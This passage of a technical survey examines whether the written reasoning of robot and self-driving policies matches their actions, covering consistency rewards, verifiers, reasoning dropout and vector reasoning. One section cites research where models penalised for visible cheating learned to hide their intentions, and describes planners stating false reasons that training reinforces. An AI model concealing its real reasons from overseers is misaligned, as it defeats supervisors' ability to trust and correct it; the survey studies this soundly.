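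Foutter and colleagues also tested how the planners responded to rare hazards. They took 66 German scenes and had Gemini draw one hazard into each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the edit. A response counted only if it earned the top score.

| Planner | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both fit each other and the hazard |
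|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the general judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained on path error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but this is about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The path responded in about 21 scenes, against ten for Alpamayo 1.5. This difference is larger, but Alpamayo 1.5 also differs in size, data and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. For the planner trained on path error from the same starting point, the path responded in 16 scenes, and chance could also produce the difference between 21 and 16.

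The Pinocchio-trained planner changed its path appropriately in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning and path both fitted the hazard in only five. In at least 16 scenes, the car responded sensibly but its reasoning did not give a matching explanation. The strict scoring may exaggerate this number, but the result suggests that even after training for consistency, the image could change the path without a corresponding change in the reasoning.

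A planner can pass all five checks even if its reasoning chain played no part in choosing the path. Foutter and colleagues scored paths against recorded drives, so their results also do not show how errors would accumulate if the planner controlled the car.

### Checking the chain against the world

Some rewards compare the text with facts outside the policy. Ko, Chen and colleagues, in *Bridging Physical Reasoning and Task Generalization via Visual Action Outcome Reasoning Alignment*, trained a vision-language model on simulated physics puzzles. When they rewarded success alone, they saw chains that contradicted the physics and chains that did not match the model's own action. Their method, VAORA, translates the chain and the visual observations into the same set of symbols so that a program can compare them. One reward scores statements about the initial scene. Another scores statements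 about the effects of the action:

r = r_DQN (1 + R_collision + R_placement)

A separate network estimates r_DQN, the probability that the action will succeed. The other two terms score the chain's statements about collisions and placement. If each term is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one, an action with a 0.8 chance of success earns a reward of 2.4 when both statements are correct and 0.8 when both are wrong. An action with a 0.05 chance of success earns at most 0.15, so the model gains little by accurately describing an action that will probably fail.

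The formula can still give a predictable action a higher reward than one more likely to succeed. An action with a 0.5 chance of success and a correct description receives a reward of 1.5, which is more than an action with a 0.9 chance and a wrong description receives. Ko and colleagues report that the trained model generalised to new puzzles, another physics environment and questions about physical events.

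A robot simulator could supply similar checks, since it records whether the gripper is holding the moka pot. Statements about this kind of fact were among the least accurate when Karnik and colleagues examined DeepThinkVLA's chains. Rewarding accurate statements would reduce false ones, but the robot could still act without using the true ones. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) proposes a related method for robot policies. It checks the chain against the action and its expected outcome, and bases rewards on the results. It also trains offline, which would suit physical robots that cannot safely learn through trial and error.

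No simulator can supply the facts about a real image, so a model has to judge them. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about where objects are. One judge checks whether the chain of reasoning leads to the answer, and another scores each sentence against the image. A separate measure compares the positions given in the chain with the true ones.

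Their method treats these scores as constraints instead of giving each a fixed weight. Training maximises accuracy on the condition that average consistency and grounding stay above set levels. In the standard form of this technique, the weight λ on a constraint changes after each update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − C))

C is the current average score, c is the required level and η is a step size. The weight on consistency grows when consistency is below the required level and shrinks once the model meets it. Foutter and colleagues derive Pinocchio's reward from a similar constrained problem, but they keep the weights fixed. The method also normalises each reward separately, which prevents a reward that varies widely between attempts from dominating the others.

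Across seven sets of questions, the share of reasoning chains inconsistent with their answers fell to 1.7%, from a starting figure given as 24.5% in the paper's abstract and 26.1% in its conclusion. Grounding improved by 13 points, and accuracy was about 2% higher than with standard GRPO. However, comparing a chain with a short answer, as in this setting, is much easier than comparing it with 70 motor values.

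A third approach leaves the text alone and scores a visible intermediate step. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, studied models that crop an image to examine it more closely before answering. When two earlier models answered correctly, their crops contained the object in question only 57% and 43% of the time. The researchers blame rewards that paid for correct answers, or for using the tool at all, without regard to what the crop showed. They trained their own model with

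R = λ_acc r_acc + λ_tool r_tool

The first term of the reward is for a correct answer. For the second, a judge decides whether the crop contains useful evidence. The judge receives the question and the crop, but not the chain of thought or the code that made the crop. In early experiments, Hou and colleagues found that judging the text and code was unreliable and expensive. Withholding the text also prevents persuasive writing from influencing the judge. The reward penalises very large crops, which would otherwise be an easy way to include the right object.

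Faithful cropping increased without a loss of accuracy. The reward does not ensure that the model uses what it finds, since the model could crop the right object and then answer from other clues. The closest match for robots is *VLA-Thinker*. A developer could score its zoom requests the same way.

### A possible cost to reasoning about unusual cases

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether driving policies understand what causes a car's behaviour. They used 7,285 questions about real scenes, such as whether a car that drove through a green light would still have done so if the light had been red. Some questions are about objects that are easy to see but irrelevant, such as a parked car. They compared several driving policies with general models built on the same or a closely related base. Three of the policies had been trained with reinforcement learning.

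| Policy | What the reward covered | What training updated | General model | Driving policy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | reasoning quality, consistency, path | whole policy | 70.56% | 36.86% | −33.7 |
| RecogDrive | simulated safety and comfort | path planner only | 62.91% | 54.25% | −8.7 |
| OpenREAD | answers to driving questions, path error | whole policy | 66.04% | 63.76% | −2.3 |

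The largest loss occurred in the policy trained with a consistency reward. Chembu and colleagues suggest that this reward ties the reasoning to ordinary driving. Reasoning about what would happen under a red light does not match the path for a green one, so training might discourage it even when it is correct.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but comparing these three policies cannot settle it, because they differ in their base models, data and supervised training as well as in their rewards. OpenREAD was rewarded for answering driving questions, which is practice for this kind of test. RecogDrive's language model stayed frozen during reinforcement learning, so its entire loss must have come from elsewhere, most likely supervised fine-tuning. The same could be true of much of Alpamayo's loss. In two of the three pairs, the general model tested is also a different version from the policy's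 stated base model.

Part of Alpamayo's loss may come from failing to answer in the required form, because its score is below the 45.8% that random guessing would earn and the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. This probably doesn't explain all of the loss, since two judge models also rated its written reasoning lower, at 0.71 out of 2 compared with 1.19 for the general model.

Chembu and colleagues note that they did not run a controlled experiment. A better test would evaluate the four planners from the reward experiment in *Alpamayo-R1* on the same questions, since those planners share a starting point and differ only in the rewards used to train them.

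The same paper reports a small test of whether the car's path depends on the written reasoning. In one scene, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's chain with five others, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The path did not change, even without the camera images and the record of the car's motion, which could mean that the inserted text never reached the part of the network that computes the path. Nguyen and colleagues and Karnik and colleagues both found that altered reasoning did change this policy's driving, so one scene is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence. But the conflicting results show that a policy trained with a consistency reward still needs to be tested after training.

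### Teaching a policy to look sound

A general objection to rewarding visible reasoning is that a developer who trains on it may lose it as a source of warnings. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a language model for signs of cheating in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

The objection is strongest against a judge that reads only the text. When trained on the judge's reward alone, the *Alpamayo-R1* planner wrote reasoning that scored higher, but its path followed that reasoning less closely. A reader would have trusted the reasoning more, even though it had become a less reliable guide to the path. Nothing suggests that the planner was concealing anything.

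Consistency rewards are less vulnerable to convincing text, because they score whether the text matches the movement. A planner that swerves while writing "lane keeping" loses reward however well it writes. The same is true if it writes a false statement that a simulator can check.

This reply covers what the policy does and what is in the scene, but not why the policy acts. Suppose a planner uses a shortcut like the one Song and colleagues exposed, slowing down only because its motion history shows that it was already slowing. It could still write that it is yielding to a pedestrian. If the image contains a pedestrian, this reasoning passes all five of Pinocchio's checks, and training reinforces the false reason.

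Once a test becomes part of the reward, a good result on it is no longer independent evidence, so developers can limit the damage by keeping some tests out of the reward. For instance, if training rewards agreement between the manoeuvre and the path, they can swap object names or reverse the motion record only during evaluation. The best reward depends on which problem the developer has measured.

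| Problem found | Reward to try | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain gives poor reasons for the right manoeuvre | Judge that compares it with an expert's chain | Annotated chains and a reliable judge | The text improves but the action does not follow it |
| The path contradicts the stated manoeuvre | Rule that matches words with movement | Manoeuvres that software can recognise | The text only forecasts the movement, or both are wrong |
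| Steps within the chain contradict one another | Learned critic | Labelled contradictions and repeated human checks | The policy learns the labeller's errors |
| The chain misreports the scene or the result | Check against a simulator or image | Access to the simulator's state, or an image judge | True statements have no effect on the action |
| The policy zooms in on the wrong things | Judge that sees only the zoomed image | A visible intermediate step | The policy ignores the right evidence |
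| Editing the chain does not change the action | Reward for dependence, combined with a consistency rule | Extra runs with altered chains | The action depends on the text in a way no reader would expect |

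## Deciding how far to rely on the reasoning at run time

After training a policy, a developer still has to decide whether and how to use its reasoning chain at run time. Writing the chain takes most of the time in a DeepThinkVLA query, and the arm's movements do not reliably match it. Some developers keep the text and check the movements against it. Others train with text but leave it out in operation, or replace it with internal vectors. These choices affect what a human supervisor can read and how far they can rely on it.

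### Checking the movement against the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, kept the written reasoning and filtered out movements that did not follow it. Their policy writes out the steps in the task, the steps already done and the current step, such as picking up the soup. It then moves until it generates a marker to think again, so one plan step can cover many action chunks.

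After the policy writes each new plan step, the software samples ten action sequences from it. One might grasp the soup and another the cream cheese beside it. Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator until the policy is due to write the next step. GPT-4o then receives the plan step, an image from the start of the task and two images of the simulated result, and judges whether the result fulfils the step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

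The researchers tested this on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, with 50 attempts per task, and on thirteen new combinations of skills from the training data.

| Test condition | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instruction | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
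| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

The check raised success by 7 to 20 points, more than chance would explain. It worked because the plans were usually right. On familiar tasks, a version of the policy trained on the smallest dataset wrote a correct plan every time, and most failures came from movements that did not follow the plan.

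The filter can only choose among the movements the policy proposes. When Wu and colleagues trained the policy on ten tasks, the filter did not help with new combinations (18% without it, 16% with it). The filter also needs a prediction of each movement's result. The researchers used the simulator itself, so their predictions were nearly perfect, but a physical robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of its surroundings.

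Checking ten candidates instead of one raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. The average is this low because each GPT-4o query, which takes seven to ten seconds, covers many steps. A physical robot could not start a sequence until its predicted result had passed the check, so it would probably pause for several seconds at each plan step.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on the written plan. A verifier that judged the same ten candidates against the original instruction might also have rejected the one that grasped the cream cheese.

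Still, the filter lets the written plan influence the robot through the software around the policy, even if the policy ignores the plan when it moves. The software picks one of ten candidate movements by comparing their results with the plan, so changing "soup" to "butter" would change what the robot does, provided one of the candidates picks up the butter.

*From Reasoning to Action* avoids the repeated sampling by training the policy's source of random noise to make movements that match the chain more likely. At run time, the policy draws one noise sample and refines it into an action chunk in ten passes. This is faster, but nothing stops the policy from making a movement that departs from the chain.

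### Checking the plan itself

The verifier in *Do What You Say* compares the result with the current plan step, not with the user's instruction. If the user asks for butter and the policy plans to fetch cheese, a movement that fetches the cheese passes. The verifier could even make a planning error worse. When DeepThinkVLA completed the right task despite a false reasoning chain, a verifier that enforced the chain would have rejected the successful movement.

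*Verify2Act* (2026) checks the plan before the robot moves. A vision-language model proposes a plan, a learned model predicts its result, and a scoring network compares the prediction with the goal. Every plan the system executed was correct, while the comparison methods executed a wrong plan in 5% to 7% of episodes. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the prediction. With a different predictive model, 38% of plans ran unverified because the system ran out of attempts to replan. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones.

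Karnik and colleagues correct the chain while the policy is writing it. They trained a separate model to estimate, from the camera images and the text so far, whether the finished chain will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

new probability of w ∝ π(w | o, text so far) · exp(β (g(w) − ḡ))

Here g(w) is the estimated log-odds of a correct chain if token w comes next, ḡ is the average of g over the ten candidates, and β sets the strength of the correction. With β at 10, the value used for DeepThinkVLA, the correction multiplies the probability of a token whose log-odds are 0.1 above average by about 2.7, relative to a token with average log-odds.

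In the driving planner Alpamayo 1.5, this correction raised the share of correct reasoning chains from 75.9% to 90.0%. Over all 888 simulated scenes, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. On the 300 scenes where the uncorrected planner had strayed furthest from the recorded path, it fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. A planner tends to do better on a second attempt at scenes chosen for its poor results, even without a better method. But picking the best of four complete chains left the collision rate on the same scenes at 15.3%, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The correction increased the planner's computing time by about 81%.

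DeepThinkVLA's text improved just as much. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct statements about what to do next rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet success on LIBERO-Plus went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the new text affected what the arm did but did not make it succeed more often.

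### Training with reasoning and leaving it out

If the text has so little effect at run time, a developer might use it only for training. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) does this with a policy called ERVLA. Its method, reasoning dropout, replaces the chain in about half of the training examples with an empty placeholder and leaves the demonstrated movement unchanged. The policy therefore learns to act with or without a chain, and it ran without one in the benchmark tests. DeepThinkVLA had not been trained to act without a chain before researchers blanked its chains.

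ERVLA, which trains on reasoning chains but does not write them at run time, succeeded on 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without chains. DeepThinkVLA, which does write its chains at run time, scored 79.0%. This gap does not show that skipping the chains is better, because ERVLA also started from a different vision-language model, computes its movements with a separate network, and trained on 978,743 robot demonstrations with reasoning added (about 2,600 hours).

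Such differences can matter more than whether the policy writes a chain. The policy π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 85.5% in the ERVLA comparison. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 69.0% for a version trained only on LIBERO demonstrations.

The 16-point gain from chains within ERVLA also depended on an auxiliary training exercise, in which the vision-language model proposes several movements and predicts how far each is from the demonstrated one. When the researchers removed this exercise but kept the chains, the success rate fell to 61.9%, below that of the version without chains.

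The same paper helps explain why writing more text may not improve success. In a simpler policy that generated text and movement as one stream, training on one extra annotated dataset made little difference on VLABench, a harder set of robot tasks. Training on four such datasets lowered success by 2.2 to 3.6 points. The researchers blame unreliable annotations, such as boxes around objects that jump between nearly identical frames, and mistakes in the text that carry over into the movement.

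The content of the chain also mattered. Without chains or extra datasets, the simpler policy succeeded on 19.0% of VLABench. Chains that contained only the goal lowered this by 1.2 points, while chains that described the coming movement, such as "move left 4 cm", raised it by 4.1 points. Using all the types of text together raised it by 8.2 points. DeepThinkVLA's chains mostly name the next subgoal, which may be one reason they add so little at run time.

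Lu and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that ERVLA lacks. They trained three versions of each policy on the same data, with the same vision-language model. One version was trained without reasoning. The other two learned to write reasoning chains, but only one gave its movement network access to them.

| Measure | No chains in training | Movement network reads the chain | Movement network cannot read it |
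|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Time per query on LIBERO | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Simulated driving score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Kilometres per driving infraction | 0.87 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Button-pressing task | 7.7% | 73.3% | 74.3% |

Learning to write the chain produced nearly all the benefit on LIBERO-Plus, and having the movement network read it added 0.6 points. Lu and colleagues point out that the policy writes the chain from the same input the movement network already receives, so reading it adds computation but no new information.

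The driving results are less uniform. On infractions, which are at-fault collisions or departures from the road, the planner that could not read its reasoning chain did no better than the one trained without reasoning. The test used 441 scenes, so the difference could be chance, but a developer of driving software should check infraction rates before dropping the reasoning text.

Evidence from physical robots also favours keeping the written reasoning. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that, on 90 LIBERO tasks, a policy with reasoning dropout matched one that wrote out its reasoning, at around 90% success. On real-robot tasks, the policy that wrote out its reasoning performed best, although the versions that didn't were about three times as fast.

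Reasoning can therefore improve a policy by changing what its network learns, even if the policy writes no reasoning at run time. A developer could still have the policy write a chain while the arm moves, which Lu and colleagues suggest as future work for safety-critical uses. But if the movement network doesn't receive the chain as input, editing the chain cannot change the current movement. The chain would be a commentary on the movement, perhaps an accurate one, because the same network computes the internal state used to produce both.

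The button-pressing task is an exception. The robot has to press a button a given number of times, but the camera image does not show the count so far. The policy keeps a written list of completed steps and reads it at every later query. It can write each entry while the arm is moving, so the list adds no delay. A supervisor who reads this list sees information that the policy needs for its next decision.

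### Reasoning in internal vectors

Another way to save time is to keep an intermediate step without writing it in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that text is too coarse for controlling a robot. A step such as "pick up the bowl" stays the same over many action chunks, so it gives little information about the movement needed now, and words convey exact shapes and distances poorly.

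The policy computes up to two vectors, compresses each to 128 numbers, and uses them to plan the next 16 motor commands. During training, a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, must predict the demonstrated movement from the same vectors. This encourages the policy to produce vectors that another copy can use, but it does not make them true or readable. Two copies with the same history could share a code that no person understands.

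On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording of instructions and the task, average success was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. Without the vectors it was 60.6%, so they contributed a little over half of the gain. The improvement was largest when objects had moved or the task had changed. On a physical two-armed robot, the average share of subtasks completed rose from 49% to 69% over four tasks, with ten attempts at each. None of these experiments compared the policy with an otherwise identical one that wrote text, so they do not test the claim that text is too coarse.

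*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares reasoning in vectors with reasoning in text. With about 144 milliseconds per query, the vector policy succeeded 98.3% of the time, the text policy 78.8%, and a policy with no reasoning 91.2%. The text policy had to cut its chains short to meet the time limit, so the result shows that vectors suit a tight time limit, not that they are better than a complete chain. In *Fast-ThinkAct*, Huang, Man and colleagues (2026) report delays up to 89.3% shorter than those of policies that write out their reasoning.

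The drawback is that a supervisor cannot read the vectors. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted them in two dimensions and found that they changed with the task. When someone threw the target socks from the left of the table to the right, the vectors moved toward the pattern for socks on the right. The researchers call such plots "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs". A plot can show that the policy's internal state changed, but not what the policy was about to do or why.

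*Think Less, Act Early* instead trained small models, called probes, to read facts such as task progress from the vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. Huang and colleagues describe their vectors as "verbalizable", meaning they can be put into words. Those words would need the same tests as an ordinary chain of thought, plus a test of whether changing the vectors changes both the words and the movement in matching ways, as it should.

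*Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) starts training with written chains of reasoning and gradually replaces them with vectors. A developer could inspect the text in the early stages, but this would not reveal what the policy computes once the text is gone.

### What a displayed chain can tell a supervisor

A supervisor might use a robot's written reasoning to predict its next movement, explain a past one, or change what it does. Good prediction requires only that the text match the movement, and a consistency reward can achieve this even if editing the text would not change the movement.

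| Design | What the text can tell a supervisor | What editing the text does |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes a chain and reads it | What the robot may do next, as reliably as past agreement suggests | Depends on the policy and the kind of statement |
| Software also rejects movements that do not fit the plan | What result the software expects from the chosen movement | Changes which movements pass, if the policy proposes a suitable one |
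| The policy trains with chains but does not read them when moving | Nothing if it writes no text, otherwise a commentary | Nothing for the current movement, but possibly later ones if the text serves as memory |
| The policy reasons in vectors | Nothing, unless another model translates them | Nothing, unless the edit also changes the vectors |

The supervisor also needs time to read. At 20 simulation steps a second, the rate Lu and colleagues give for LIBERO, DeepThinkVLA's ten-step interval between chains lasts half a second, and fifty words take a person about twelve seconds to read. Summaries help, but not enough to keep up at that rate. In a small simulated warehouse study, Temel (2026) found in *CT-SAFR* that a display of checked reasoning cut operators' average response time from 12.3 to 4.7 seconds, which is still much longer than half a second. A plan step that lasts for a whole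 subtask is much easier to supervise than a chain that changes twice a second.

### Evidence to ask for after an accident

Suppose a self-driving car brakes sharply, another car hits it from behind, and the log contains the words "yield to the pedestrian". The recording may confirm that a pedestrian was there, but the planner may have braked for another reason. To find out why it braked, investigators need the original camera images, motion record and reasoning chain, the exact software version, and the random seed. If software chose among several paths, they also need the rejected paths and their scores.

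They can then replay the scene and change one thing at a time:

- Put the original chain back. If the car no longer brakes, the replay itself is faulty.
- Replace the chain with one that calls for keeping speed. If the car still brakes, the text was not needed for the braking.
- Remove the pedestrian from the images and let the planner write a new chain. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not needed either.
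- Change the motion record so that the car no longer appears to be slowing. If the braking stops, the planner may have been continuing its earlier motion, the kind of shortcut that Song and colleagues exposed.

Each replay needs many random samples, because even if the car brakes in all 30 samples without the pedestrian, the true rate of not braking could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Editing the image can itself disturb a planner, so investigators should make a similar edit to an irrelevant object as a control. Without such tests, they can follow up the sentence in the log as a lead but should not treat it as the cause.

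### Evidence to ask for before correcting a robot through its chain

An operator who wants to redirect a robot by editing its chain of thought needs evidence that the particular kind of edit works. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, a correct chain helped DeepThinkVLA recover from a wrong instruction. Karnik and colleagues mostly corrected statements about the grasp and the next action, and their corrections did not make the model succeed more often. An operator may therefore be able to redirect this arm by naming the right object, but not by correcting the chain to say that the gripper is empty.

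A useful test applies the edits an operator would make, in scenes where the robot is about to fail, and measures how often the movement changes as intended, whether more tasks succeed, and how often a correct edit causes a new failure. The edit also has to last, because a policy that rewrites its reasoning every half second may restore the mistake. An emergency stop should bypass both the reasoning and the policy, since even a policy that usually follows its written reasoning may ignore an edit in an emergency.
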